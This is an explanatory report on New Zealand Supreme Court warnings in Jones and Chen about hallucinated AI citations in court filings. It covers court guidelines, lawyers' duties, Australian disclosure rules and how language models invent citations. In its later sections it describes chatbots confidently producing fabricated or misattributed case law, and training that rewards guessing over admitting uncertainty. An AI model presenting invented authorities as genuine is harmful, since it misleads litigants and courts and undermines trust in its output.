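# The New Zealand Supreme Court's warning on unverified AI citations, and how to meet it

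## What the Supreme Court said, and to whom

On 11 February 2026, in *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei*, New Zealand's highest court, the Supreme Court, warned that a person who relies on false citations in court may, in a serious case, be obstructing justice or committing contempt of court, which is punishable conduct that interferes with the administration of justice. The warning includes citations that artificial intelligence (AI) software has made up and nobody has checked. On 1 May, the same three judges returned to the warning in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (NZ) Ltd* and mentioned another possible consequence, a sanction in costs, which are money one party must pay towards another's legal expenses.

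The warning dates from February, although a reader of the legal press could easily think it came in June. On 10 June 2026, the LawFuel article *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* combined *Jones* with a separate story about the law firm Bell Gully's decision to give all its lawyers the legal AI platform Harvey. Bell Gully had announced that agreement on 23 July 2025, more than six months before the Court gave judgment.

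### Courts, leave and cited cases

The Family Court, a division of the District Court, deals with disputes over children and relationships. The High Court sits above it, hears larger civil claims and examines whether lower courts and officials have acted lawfully (judicial review). Appeals from the High Court go to the Court of Appeal and then, occasionally, to the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court hears appeals only occasionally, because a party must first get its permission, called leave to appeal. Under the Senior Courts Act 2016, the judges grant leave only if they think it necessary in the interests of justice to hear the appeal. An appeal can qualify because it raises a question of general or public importance, or because a substantial miscarriage of justice may have occurred. The Court refused leave in both *Jones* and *Chen*, so it never heard either appeal.

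New Zealand judges decide cases partly by looking at earlier ones, and a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it. A party who wants a judge to accept a legal proposition therefore cites an authority for it, such as a decided case, a statute or a legal text. Everyone in the courtroom assumes that the authority exists. When it does not, the other side can spend hours looking for it, and if nobody notices, the judge may state the law wrongly.

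Each recent judgment also carries a neutral citation, a reference issued by the court. In [2026] NZSC 1, the bracketed number is the year, NZSC stands for the Supreme Court of New Zealand, and the 1 means that *Jones* was the first judgment in the Court's numbering for that year. Each neutral citation belongs to only one judgment, so the judges in *Chen* could see at once that a reference in the papers before them belonged to another company's case.

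In computing, AI output is called "hallucinated" when it reads like fact but is false. A hallucinated citation may point to a case that does not exist, or it may give a real case the wrong reference. A misattributed authority is a real case that does not support the proposition for which a party cites it. The papers that Mr Jones and Ms Chen filed contained both kinds of error.

### Jones v Family Court at Whangārei

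Mr Jones (a pseudonym used in the judgment) was in the middle of a long Family Court dispute over the care of a child. He asked for a safety hearing, a non-statutory screening exercise in which the Family Court works out whether a parent can safely see a child without supervision. The court declined. Mr Jones sought judicial review in the High Court and lost, then lost again in the Court of Appeal. He asked the Court of Appeal to recall (reopen) its judgment, but it refused.

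In the underlying dispute, Mr Jones wanted the Family Court to deal with his safety hearing before it dealt with an application for a protection order by the other party, Ms Smith. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both rejected that. The Court of Appeal considered that the Family Court had to settle the protection proceedings first, because the result would inform any decision about unsupervised access. The Supreme Court found nothing to suggest an error in that approach, and no question of general or public importance.

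By then Mr Jones was instead challenging the Court of Appeal's refusal to let a McKenzie friend, a lay helper for a person without a lawyer, sit beside him at his hearing. The helper was to offer "silent assistance, including document management and note-taking". The Court of Appeal had allowed the helper to take notes from the public gallery, but not to sit at the bar table with the parties and their lawyers. The Supreme Court judges accepted that refusing a McKenzie friend could, in some case, raise a question important enough for them to hear. They did not think this case did, because Mr Jones's appeal was so weak in law that having the helper at the bar table could not have changed the outcome.

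That decided the application. Mr Jones had filed part of it only slightly late, so the judges extended the time and then refused leave. They discussed his citations only after that, under a separate heading about the use of AI to write submissions.

The whole warning is in paragraph 7. The judges said Mr Jones had cited a number of authorities that appeared to be hallucinations by an AI application. In a footnote, they gave three examples of a real case name with a wrong citation, and mentioned four other genuine cases that he had cited wrongly and to which he had misattributed propositions of law. They said that misuse of AI has serious implications for the administration of justice and public confidence in it, and that anyone filing submissions "must ensure all authorities referred to are genuine and correctly cited". They then quoted a guideline for non-lawyers appearing in court, from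 one of three sets on generative AI that the New Zealand judiciary issued on 7 December 2023 (the others are for lawyers and for judges). It makes non-lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they give the court and requires them to check anything a chatbot has told them before using it.

The last sentence of the paragraph was the most widely repeated. The judges warned that anyone who relies on false citations, which include "the unverified outputs of AI applications", could "in serious cases" be in contempt of court or be obstructing justice.

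That sentence is about false citations, of which AI outputs are only one kind, but several summaries have misstated it. *Supreme Court issues warning on AI use* (2026), by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, reported that "unsupervised use of AI" in submissions can amount to contempt. The judges did not go that far. A litigant whose chatbot produced only genuine, relevant and correctly cited cases would fall outside the sentence, however little supervision there had been. The sentence also covers cases that somebody invented without AI, which the firm's summary leaves out.

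Another firm, Anthony Harper, wrote in *Legal consequences of AI hallucinations* (2026) that the cases Mr Jones cited "simply did not exist". That is wrong, or at least imprecise, for the examples in the footnote, which paired real case names with real citations that did not match them. The distinction has some practical importance, because a person who searches for such a case by name will find a real judgment and may stop there.

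The judges wrote only that the authorities "appear" to come from an AI application. They made no finding about which application it was or how Mr Jones had used it.

The Court ordered him to pay Ms Smith $500 because, as it said in the order, she had filed submissions in response to his application. The payment was not a fine for using AI. The other respondent, the Family Court, did not appear and received nothing.

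### Chen v Goodmore Investments

Ms Chen's case arose from property loans, not a family matter. She had tried to refinance a portfolio of properties, some held personally and some through companies and a trust. In January 2021 Goodmore Investments, a property financier, lent the money to refinance four of them on 12-month interest-only terms. The borrowers defaulted. Goodmore released three of the properties in return for two partial repayments. In June 2023 it accepted an offer of $2.15 million for the fourth, despite Ms Chen's attempts to stop it. A second financier, Tawa Trade Finance, made two loans in 2022, which also went unpaid. Tawa sold two properties at auction but was still owed money.

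Ms Chen and the companies sued both lenders. They argued mainly that the lenders had acted oppressively under the Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Act 2003, and also that Goodmore had sold too cheaply. The High Court gave both lenders summary judgment, which is judgment without a full trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld it. The Court of Appeal considered that these were commercial loans, so the extra protections for consumer borrowers did not apply.

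The Supreme Court dismissed four applications for leave to appeal, two against the main judgments and two against the Court of Appeal's refusal to halt enforcement. The proposed appeals raised essentially factual questions and had no realistic prospect of success. Ms Chen relied on a February 2022 valuation of $5.05 million for the property that sold for $2.15 million, but the valuation was no longer relevant by the time of the sale. She also made three new allegations. Two had no supporting evidence. The third was that Tawa had not been a registered financial service provider, which would have mattered only if the loans had been consumer loans.

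The AI passage came next, again under its own heading. In paragraph 16 the judges found that many of Ms Chen's authorities were irrelevant or did not exist, and that in either case they appeared to be hallucinations of a generative AI application. The cases described as non-existent did not exist, unlike the footnoted examples in *Jones*. Her submissions also presented a real case about contract interpretation as one about oppressive lending. The judges then repeated two sentences from *Jones*, on the implications of misuse and on the duty to cite genuine authorities correctly.

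In paragraph 17, the Court said that such misuse of AI may in serious cases be obstruction of justice or contempt, and that some cases may call for costs sanctions. It would not take that step "in all the circumstances of this case".

The judges did not say in *Chen* which circumstances they had in mind. They did not say, for example, whether a larger number of false authorities or a failure to heed an earlier warning would have been enough. In *Jones*, in February, they said that reliance on false citations might be contempt, while in *Chen* they referred to "such misuse", meaning misuse of AI in legal proceedings. They probably intended no change, as they were plainly restating their earlier remark. The May judgment sharpens the February one only by adding a mention of a costs sanction.

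Ms Chen still had to pay each of the two lenders $2,500. Both had retained lawyers and filed submissions, and an unsuccessful applicant ordinarily contributes to that expense. The payments cannot have been a costs sanction, because the Court had just declined to impose one.

### Remarks, not rulings

Both filers represented themselves without a lawyer. Ms Chen had also tried to act for her companies without permission, and the judges treated the applications as hers alone. The Court did not find that either filer was in contempt or had obstructed justice.

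Neither result depended on the warning. Without paragraph 7 of *Jones*, or paragraphs 16 and 17 of *Chen*, every order would still stand on the reasons that come before. The warning is therefore *obiter dictum*, a remark that is not needed for the decision, and does not bind later courts as a ruling does. Lower courts will still hesitate to ignore a considered statement by the final court, especially one the same judges have made twice. LawFuel reported that the judges dismissed Mr Jones's application "after identifying" the hallucinated cases, which wrongly suggests that finding them led to the dismissal.

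A second judgment made clear that the false citations were not among the Court's reasons for refusing leave. Within a week of the first judgment, Ms Chen asked the Court to recall it, explaining that she was not a lawyer, that her lawyer of choice had been overseas, and that she had used the hallucinated authorities in good faith. (The Court had said only that the citations appeared to be AI-generated, and her explanation comes close to confirming it.) On 8 May the judges refused her request in a judgment with the same name, *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* (2026), [2026] NZSC 54. They wrote that her explanation was "beside the point" because it did not bear on their reasons for refusing leave. Her good faith might have been relevant if the false authorities had counted against her application.

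She applied for recall once more. On 26 May, in *Chen v Goodmore Investments (New Zealand) Ltd* [2026] NZSC 63, the Court refused again and directed its registrar to accept no more recall applications from her in the proceeding. The judgment did not mention AI. The Court ordered her to pay Goodmore $1,200 because Goodmore had filed submissions in response, but awarded nothing to Tawa, which had not appeared. As in *Jones*, this fits the reading that these awards depend on the work the other side has had to do.

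### Why lawyers took it as addressed to them

On its face, the warning was for lay people. Two lay people had prompted it, and the only guideline the judges quoted, in paragraph 7, is the one for non-lawyers, although MinterEllisonRuddWatts wrote that the Court had endorsed the judiciary's guidelines generally. Yet law firms and professional bodies wrote about *Jones* as a problem for the profession.

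They had good grounds in the text, because the central sentence applies to persons filing submissions and makes no exception for lawyers. The judges' choice of precedent is stronger evidence. For the proposition about contempt they cited the English High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a case about lawyers. According to the summary in the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases, and in a companion matter a solicitor had relied on his client's research without checking it, although 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious or materially misquoted. In *Chen* the judges also referred to *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, to which the regulator of English solicitors was a party. Since the judges took the standard from cases about lawyers and applied it to people without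 legal training, it would be odd if New Zealand lawyers were exempt.

The warning also arguably applies to lawyers because of the duties they already owe the court. A self-represented litigant may not know that chatbots invent cases, or how to look a case up, but a lawyer has the training and databases to check, and professional rules already forbid misleading a judge. Antony Holden, writing for the law firm Wotton Kearney, concluded that the Court's observations apply to lawyers with "equal – indeed greater – force". MinterEllisonRuddWatts thought the implications "considerably more severe" for lawyers and their clients. The New Zealand Bar Association's *AI, Accuracy and Advocacy* acknowledged that the remarks concerned a self-represented litigant but called them a pointed reminder for the profession. A line at the foot of that article discloses that AI produced it and staff reviewed it.

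The Supreme Court has not yet had to decide how to treat a New Zealand lawyer who files a hallucinated case, so its warning is not a ruling about lawyers. The firms were predicting what the court would do, and their prediction seems likely to be right.

### From February to August

The Court of Appeal dealt with the same problem before the Supreme Court did, in *Wikeley v Kea Investments* in November 2024. A party had submitted a memorandum drafted with generative AI that referred to nonexistent decisions, RNZ reported in *Legal scholar concerned about use of artificial intelligence in court* (2025). The judges in *Jones* cited *Wikeley* in a footnote.

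News of *Jones* reached lawyers within days. The New Zealand Law Society's *Courts roundup 12 February* (misdated 2025 in its title) repeated the warning almost word for word in its digest for the week after the judgment. The law firm Jackson Russell published a note on 2 March. After *Chen*, the subject spread to the general media, and on 26 May Newstalk ZB discussed it with Joshua Yuvaraj, a law expert at Auckland University, in *Expert issues warning as more people utilise AI in court* (2026). Anthony Harper and MinterEllisonRuddWatts published notes on *Jones* on 28 May and 8 June respectively. Lawyers had been discussing the warning for four months by the time LawFuel brought in Bell Gully.

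Around the middle of the year, the law firm Buddle Findlay, in *AI updates*, counted "at least two warnings" from the Supreme Court to self-represented litigants. Two still looks like the right number up to mid-August. The Courts of New Zealand's official list of judgments had reached [2026] NZSC 112 by 17 August, and no judgment after 1 May is known to have repeated or extended the warning. A later warning could have been missed, because the list gives only names, numbers and dates, and in both *Jones* and *Chen* the passage on AI came near the end of a judgment about something else.

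## What the rules require of anyone who files

Anyone who files documents in a New Zealand court may use AI to prepare them, and need not say so unless the court asks. The judiciary's December 2023 guidelines on generative AI (the GenAI guidelines) require filers to make sure the documents are accurate and to keep certain information out of chatbots. Lawyers must also obey a legally binding code of conduct, which they can breach by filing a false citation, even in good faith.

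### Who the guidelines cover

Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence in courts and tribunals* (2023) include one version for lawyers and another for non-lawyers. The non-lawyer version covers self-represented litigants, McKenzie friends, employment advocates, and lay advocates in the Youth and Family Courts.

Both versions apply in the general courts, from the District Court to the Supreme Court, and in specialist courts such as the Employment Court, the Environment Court and the Māori Land Court. They also apply in the Waitangi Tribunal and in 30 other tribunals, authorities and boards. A tenant in the Tenancy Tribunal and an electrician before the Electrical Workers Registration Board have the same duties as an appellant in the Supreme Court.

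In Courts of New Zealand's *Judiciary publishes guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence in courts* (2023), which announced the guidelines, Chief Justice Dame Helen Winkelmann said that although chatbots were no substitute for a qualified lawyer, using them responsibly could improve access to justice.

### Accuracy, confidentiality and disclosure

In *Jones*, the Supreme Court quoted the duty of accuracy, which appears in both versions. Filers are responsible for what they submit to the court, even if they have never used AI. Those who use a chatbot must also check its output. For a cited case, this means that a person checks, against an authoritative source, that the case exists, that the citation is correct and that the case supports the proposition. The guidelines do not set out these steps, but a filer who skips one has no good reason to think the citation is accurate.

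For lawyers, the judiciary added that an "appropriately qualified person" should check everything a chatbot has generated. Non-lawyers should check legal information with a lawyer "if possible", and can also use free resources from the Ministry of Justice, Community Law, the Citizens Advice Bureau and the Law Society. This is the weakest part of the non-lawyers' version, because people who represent themselves often have no lawyer to ask and the guidelines never explain how to look up a judgment. Both versions do warn that a chatbot may confirm false information when a user asks whether it is true, which rules out asking the chatbot to check its own answers.

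As a general rule, people who file should enter only public information into a chatbot. They must not enter anything private, confidential or legally privileged (a lawyer's advice, for example), or anything under a suppression order, which is a court's ban on publishing a name or other details. The judiciary's reason was that some chatbots keep what users type and could repeat it to other people. Anyone who thinks they have accidentally disclosed such information should contact the court registry as soon as possible. Lawyers should also switch off the chat history where the product allows it.

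A self-represented litigant who strictly follows the guidelines and enters only public information into a chatbot will probably get little help from it. The guidelines suggest that a chatbot may help organise the facts of a case more clearly, but the user must first type them in, and most of the facts in a private dispute are not public. A parent in a dispute over a child would have to leave out nearly everything that matters. The safest uses are therefore general ones, such as asking what a legal term means or how to lay out submissions.

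What a litigant types into a chatbot also carries a risk. In 2025, courts and lawyers abroad were debating whether a public chatbot is a "digital stranger", in which case telling it something might forfeit legal privilege. DLA Piper's *Update on generative AI* (2026) reported on 31 March that decisions in other countries had begun to answer such questions, but New Zealand had no case law or regulatory framework to settle them.

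The guidelines don't require people to volunteer that they used a chatbot, but a court or tribunal may ask, or may require them to disclose it. The judiciary reasoned that anyone who has followed the guidelines, especially by checking for accuracy, should already have dealt with the main risks. Users should also consider bias in a chatbot's output, including its neglect of Māori and Pasifika values and practices, and they are responsible for complying with copyright law.

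### What force a guideline has

The guidelines are not legislation and contain no penalties, so a litigant does not commit an offence merely by ignoring them. New Zealand has no general AI law for its justice system. According to an overview by Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, it relies on ordinary law, such as that on procedure, evidence and privacy, and on guidance from the judiciary and others.

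In practice, judges use them as a standard. In *Wikeley*, the 2024 Court of Appeal case, the other side's lawyer told the court about the litigant's undisclosed use of AI, and the litigant withdrew the memorandum. The judges thought that "no further comment is necessary" except to note the guidelines for non-lawyers, according to a customer update from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The Employment Court was similarly mild in *LMN v STC* (2025). The plaintiff had cited "Fowlie v Stonex (No 2)", complete with a neutral citation and paragraph number, and the court found that no such case existed. Thomson Reuters' *Employment Court notes apparent use of GenAI* records that the court still granted her request to vary an order for security for costs.

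A litigant who hears about the guidelines and ignores them is in a worse position. In *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile* (2026), the Employment Relations Authority noted that the applicant had continued to cite non-existent cases in final submissions after the guidelines came up, and it made a higher costs award partly because of the false citations. The guidelines made it much harder for the applicant to plead ignorance, though they did not create the power to award costs.

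The judiciary does not appear to have revised the guidelines. Both versions give 7 December 2023 as the date of first issue and of last update, and in late July 2026 the judiciary's web page, Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for use of generative artificial intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023), still had only the December 2023 documents. The guidelines were more than two years old when the Supreme Court quoted them in February 2026.

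### What binds lawyers alone

Lawyers have a second set of duties under the New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers and Conveyancers Act (Lawyers: Conduct and Client Care) Rules* (2008). The Law Society makes these rules under an Act of Parliament, with the Minister of Justice's approval, and they bind every lawyer in the country. They predate generative AI and do not mention it.

Suppose a junior solicitor takes a case from an AI tool, believes it is real and cites it in submissions, and a partner signs them without looking the case up. The submissions now cite a case that does not exist, although neither lawyer has lied.

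Rule 3 requires lawyers to act competently and to take reasonable care. A lawyer who believed a cited case was real has still not met that standard, because a careful lawyer would have opened the case. Rule 10.9 forbids conduct that is misleading, or likely to mislead anyone, "on any aspect of the lawyer's practice". The test is the likely effect on the reader, so a lawyer can breach the rule without meaning to. The New Zealand Law Society evidently considers a citation in submissions to be an aspect of a lawyer's practice, though that is arguable. Its undated reminder to the profession, *Lawyers are responsible for the contents of court documents*, warns that supplying a court with hallucinations, "even inadvertently", puts a lawyer at risk of breaching both rules.

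Rule 13.1 is less clear about inadvertent errors. It imposes "an absolute duty of honesty to the court" and forbids a lawyer to mislead or deceive the court. An inadvertent error is not dishonest, but it can mislead a judge. The Law Society mentioned the rule in its reminder but did not list it among those that such an error could breach. The judiciary cited the rule in its guidelines for lawyers, then said that lawyers must take all reasonable steps to ensure that their information is accurate, "including legal citations". On either view, a lawyer who discovers the error and does not disclose it is in much more trouble than one who never knew.

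Under rules 11 and 11.1, lawyers who practise on their own account, such as partners and sole practitioners, must also run the practice so that it meets its duty to the court, and take all reasonable steps to ensure that everyone who works there is competently supervised. The Law Society considers that letting staff use generative AI unmonitored may breach both rules. It wants firms to have a clear policy on how staff may use the tools and how the firm will monitor quality, and it suggests treating AI output like an assistant's work. At a minimum, it expects a person to check the citations independently.

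A lawyer acting in good faith can still breach the rules, but good faith affects how serious the breach is. A wilful or reckless breach is misconduct, while any other breach is the lesser "unsatisfactory conduct".

Lawyers also have a stricter duty of confidentiality. Rule 8 of the same New Zealand Law Society code requires them to keep all information about a client and the client's affairs in strict confidence indefinitely, even after the client has left. Pasting a client's documents into a public chatbot could therefore breach the code as well as the guidelines, even if no court had suppressed anything in them.

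### Should filers have to declare it?

New Zealand requires only that filings be accurate, while the Supreme Court of New South Wales also requires a statement in the document verifying the citations. Its practice note, which has applied since 3 February 2025 and is reproduced in District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), covers written submissions prepared with generative AI. The author must verify, in the body of the submissions, that every citation and reference to evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. No one may use a generative AI tool alone to do this check.

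The practice note is much stricter about evidence. Witnesses may not use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, and the affidavit must state that they did not. According to Neilson (2024), in *‘Not a substitute’: Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban*, Chief Justice Andrew Bell defended the restrictions as a way to keep inaccuracy and "laziness" out of the profession. The rules may change. Bell (2025), in *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*, invited lawyers to comment on the practice note by 18 December 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court rules from the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, still described the note as under review on 9 June 2026.

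The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, has gone further. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a Commission case must say so in the document and explain how they used it. They must also check that every detail is correct and relevant, including that each case exists and supports the point, and state that they have done so. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) explained that a person must do the checking, because the Commission does not accept one AI tool's verification of another's output. Lawyers and other professional representatives must add a hyperlink to every case they cite. Using AI only to check spelling or grammar is exempt.

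The Commission had a practical reason. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026) reports that its President, Justice Adam Hatcher, said its workload had grown by more than 70 per cent in three years. He said the labour market did not explain the growth, which coincided with the spread of generative AI. Hall & Wilcox reported that about 40 per cent of applicants in a survey for the Commission had used generative AI, while Commission members had identified it in 50 to 75 per cent of cases in the six months to March 2026. Because one figure counts applicants and the other counts cases, the gap does not show how many people were hiding their use of AI. When so many lay filings look professional, a neat document no longer suggests that a competent person has read it. Knowing that AI was involved at least helps a tribunal decide which filings to check more closely.

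*Ale v Easthope*, a New Zealand case about possession of a property, shows what a litigant can gain by disclosing AI use. The self-represented defendant told the court at the outset that ChatGPT had helped prepare the written submissions, though the guidelines did not require this disclosure. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reported that Associate Judge Gellert found the submissions "well structured and easier to comprehend" than a litigant in person might otherwise have produced. She also said the disclosure had allowed her to assess them accordingly. In *Wikeley*, by contrast, the court learned about the AI use because cited cases could not be found.

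However, one case does not show that disclosure should be compulsory. The judge praised the structure of the submissions, which would have been the same if the defendant had not disclosed using ChatGPT. Volunteering the information may also have earned some goodwill that ticking a compulsory box would not.

The case for certification is different, because a question on the form reaches people when they file. A self-represented litigant who never finds the guidelines on the judiciary's website will still see the question.

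The Fair Work Commission's *Exposure draft* (2026), a sample section for its forms, tells applicants to check that their cases exist and their quotations are correct, and warns that the Commission may otherwise dismiss the application or order costs. If Ms Chen, who pleaded good faith, had had to sign a statement before filing that she had checked her authorities, she would have either looked them up or signed something untrue. The stakes would be higher for a New Zealand lawyer, because rule 2.5 of the conduct rules already forbids lawyers to certify anything without taking appropriate steps to ensure that it is accurate.

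New Zealand's approach also has a good argument behind it. A false citation does the same harm whether it came from a chatbot, a careless textbook note or a client, and a duty of accuracy covers all of them. New South Wales requires its statement only when someone has used generative AI to prepare the submissions, so a lawyer who copies a bad citation from a client's research, unaware that AI produced it, might not think to make one. Rules about AI use also need a definition of AI. The New South Wales judges named some products for lawyers as examples of generative AI but exempted legal research software that uses AI to search judgments and legislation, although many products now both generate text and search these sources.

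The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government of the Australian state of Victoria, wrote that "disclosure is less meaningful than checking accuracy". The state's Supreme Court followed much of the Commission's advice in a practice note in May 2026, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026). But the Commission also found that fewer than a third of the Victorian lawyers it surveyed had read the court's 2024 guidelines. If New Zealand lawyers are similar, publishing guidelines on a website will not be enough to reach most of them.

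No study seems to have measured whether disclosure or certification reduces false citations, and the individual cases are poor evidence. In August 2025, six months after the New South Wales rule began, a litigant without a lawyer gave the state's Court of Appeal a hallucinated case, according to the headnote to *May v Costaras* (2025). But the litigant had used AI to write a script for oral argument, and the rule is about written submissions. The Fair Work Commission's rule is less than two months old.

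Some people will probably ignore any statement they have to sign. Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi employee, filed AI-drafted submissions in the Commission that relied on the wrong date for his dismissal. The member deciding his case wrote to him twice before the hearing, quoting the law and warning that he would very likely lose, but he went ahead anyway, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. A declaration on a form is unlikely to have stopped him. It might stop someone who did not know that chatbots invent cases, and such people are probably more common. A short statement that the filer has checked every authority, whatever tool they used, therefore seems more useful than a declaration about AI, though this is a guess until someone counts the errors.

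### Guidelines written for the chatbots of 2023

The guidelines are out of date. They refer to Bing Chat and Google Bard, which Microsoft and Google have since renamed Copilot and Gemini. More seriously, both versions state that chatbots "are not search engines" and do not give answers from authoritative sources. That was already doubtful in 2023, since Bing Chat could search the web, and it is wrong in 2026. The leading chatbots now search the web routinely, and legal products search collections of judgments before they write an answer, a design called retrieval, though a search does not guarantee that the answer is right.

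Two statements in the non-lawyers' version are also out of date. One is that chatbots cannot reach logical conclusions even when they have the relevant facts, which is plainly untrue of current models. The other is that they cannot generate documents that meet the requirements of New Zealand courts, but the defendant in *Ale v Easthope* had help from ChatGPT with submissions that the judge made a point of praising.

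The warning that chatbots have had little access to New Zealand law is only partly out of date. The law firm Rainey Collins pointed out in April 2026 that many New Zealand decisions are available only in subscription databases, so general chatbots such as ChatGPT still have limited access to them. Whether the warning applies now depends on the tool, because a legal product with a licence to the database can retrieve paywalled judgments that a web search cannot.

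The judges told lawyers that firms might one day have an in-house chatbot that protects confidential information, and that this part of the guidelines might then be less relevant. LawFuel reported that Bell Gully has since given the AI tool Harvey to a team of more than 200 lawyers, but the guidelines do not explain how a firm should decide whether such a product is safe enough. The New South Wales practice note is more helpful, allowing restricted material into an AI program only if the responsible person is satisfied that the information will stay within a controlled platform, that it will be used only for the proceeding in question and that nobody will use it to train a model.

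None of this weakens the duties. A filer is responsible for a false citation whether or not the chatbot searched the web, a suppression order applies to a secure platform as much as to a public one, and a judge who asks about AI use is entitled to a truthful answer. But a litigant whose chatbot links to real judgments may read in the guidelines that chatbots do not search, conclude that the guidelines describe older software, and skip the instruction to check.

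## How AI tools produce false citations, and how often

A chatbot assembles citations from likely pieces of text, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that does not exist. In a 2026 Princeton University test using American law, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, got about one in 15 case citations wrong, either inventing the case or giving it another case's reference. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for New Zealand law.

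### How a model writes a citation

A chatbot runs on a language model, which calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large amount of existing writing.

Suppose a litigant asks an AI model for a Supreme Court case about late appeals. In legal writing, a phrase such as "the Supreme Court held in" is often followed by two party names joined by "v", a year in square brackets, the letters NZSC and a number. The model reproduces that pattern piece by piece. If the case is famous, its name and number occur together many times in the training text, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right number. It may assign similar probabilities to dozens of numbers if the case occurs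 there only once or twice, but it still produces one of them. Reasoning is little help because nobody can work out a judgment's number from its facts, so the model has to get the number from its training text or look it up.

Unless the chatbot also searches a source, nothing checks the citation against real judgments. The model then continues with text that fits what it has already written. Because the litigant asked for a helpful case, the next paragraph may well describe a favourable ruling in the usual style of a legal summary.

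A made-up New Zealand neutral citation usually leads to a real but unrelated case, because courts number their judgments in sequence. The exception is a number higher than the court has reached that year. Something similar happened with the non-existent "Fowlie v Stonex" in *LMN v STC*. NZ Skeptics' *Can AI replace your lawyer?* (2026) traced the reference to a preliminary judgment in a dispute between a meat workers' union and the company AFFCO, but could not establish where the names had come from.

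Training can also reward guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that hallucinations persist because developers usually score models on accuracy alone. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing, and zero by declining to answer. If the test took off nine points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 90 per cent. A litigant's position is much closer to the second test, because a false citation is worse than none.

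Demir tested this on American case law. Each question contained a passage from a judgment with a holding (what an earlier case had decided) removed, and models had to choose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir swapped the right holding for a similar one from another case, so that the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. When the right answer was on the list, each of the six wrongly chose "none" less than 8 per cent of the time. These were small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and choosing from a list is not the same as drafting submissions, but the result fits the argument about guessing.

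### Why New Zealand law is more exposed

New Zealand has far fewer judgments than the United States or England, and fewer people write about them, so its citations are less likely to appear in the training text often enough for a model to reproduce them exactly. The New Zealand Law Society's *AI tools for legal research* says that training data often comes from the internet, which would leave out New Zealand's many paywalled decisions. A great deal of English, Australian and American law is also online in the same language, so a model asked about New Zealand law can easily give a foreign rule, or a case name that sounds right because it resembles many foreign ones.

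The evidence that chatbots do worse on New Zealand law is indirect. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, cite research which found that models' legal hallucinations vary between courts, periods and places, but this does not show how much worse, if at all, chatbots do in New Zealand. The local evidence consists of individual cases such as *LMN v STC*, and a handful of failures cannot give a rate. Someone could estimate one fairly easily by asking several chatbots for New Zealand submissions and looking up every case they cite.

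### Kinds of error

An invented case is only the most obvious error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, the Princeton study, sorted the false citations in real American filings into types. Taranukhin and Shwartz's broader scheme adds law that is out of date or comes from the wrong place. Five kinds matter most to a New Zealand filer:

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
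|---|---|---|
| Invented case | No such case exists. | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a self-represented litigant cited in Nevada |
| Real name, wrong reference | The case exists, but the reference belongs to another one. | The three examples in the *Jones* footnote |
| Misattributed authority | The case exists but does not support the proposition. | Ms Chen's contract interpretation case, which she cited on oppressive lending |
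| False quotation | The quoted words are not in the judgment. | A sentence about courts' power to "police themselves", wrongly credited to *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Overruled or foreign law | The case is no longer the law, or is the law somewhere else. | An Australian ruling presented as binding in New Zealand |

One citation can contain several of these errors, and some citations do not fit neatly into any row. "Fowlie v Stonex" was an invented name with a real reference. Liu and colleagues also count a wrong page number as a separate error, and the New Zealand equivalent would be a wrong paragraph number. Foreign law can be cited, as the Supreme Court did in *Jones*, but presenting it as New Zealand law is a mistake.

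A chatbot can cite a real and relevant authority and still give the wrong answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could cite a genuine rule that allows 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. That mistake would only rush the litigant, but telling someone with 30 days that they had 60 could lose them the appeal.

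Misattribution, or citing a real authority for something it does not support, is common in the cases that courts have caught. Demir reports it in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on a public tracker, or 42 per cent. A filer who confirms only that each case exists would miss these errors.

### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues collected American filings that contained AI hallucinations and reconstructed realistic prompts that could have produced them. One prompt asks for an objection on behalf of a woman who a magistrate judge thought should pay court fees. It includes details of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had at some time been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations in total.

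The researchers checked all the citations in CourtListener, a free collection of American judgments, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. They did not count misattributed authorities, so the true error rates are higher than the published ones.

The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25 per cent of their citations. A GPT-4o model from mid-2024 hallucinated only 1.23 per cent, but GPT-5.1, released more than a year later, hallucinated 6.57 per cent. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001).

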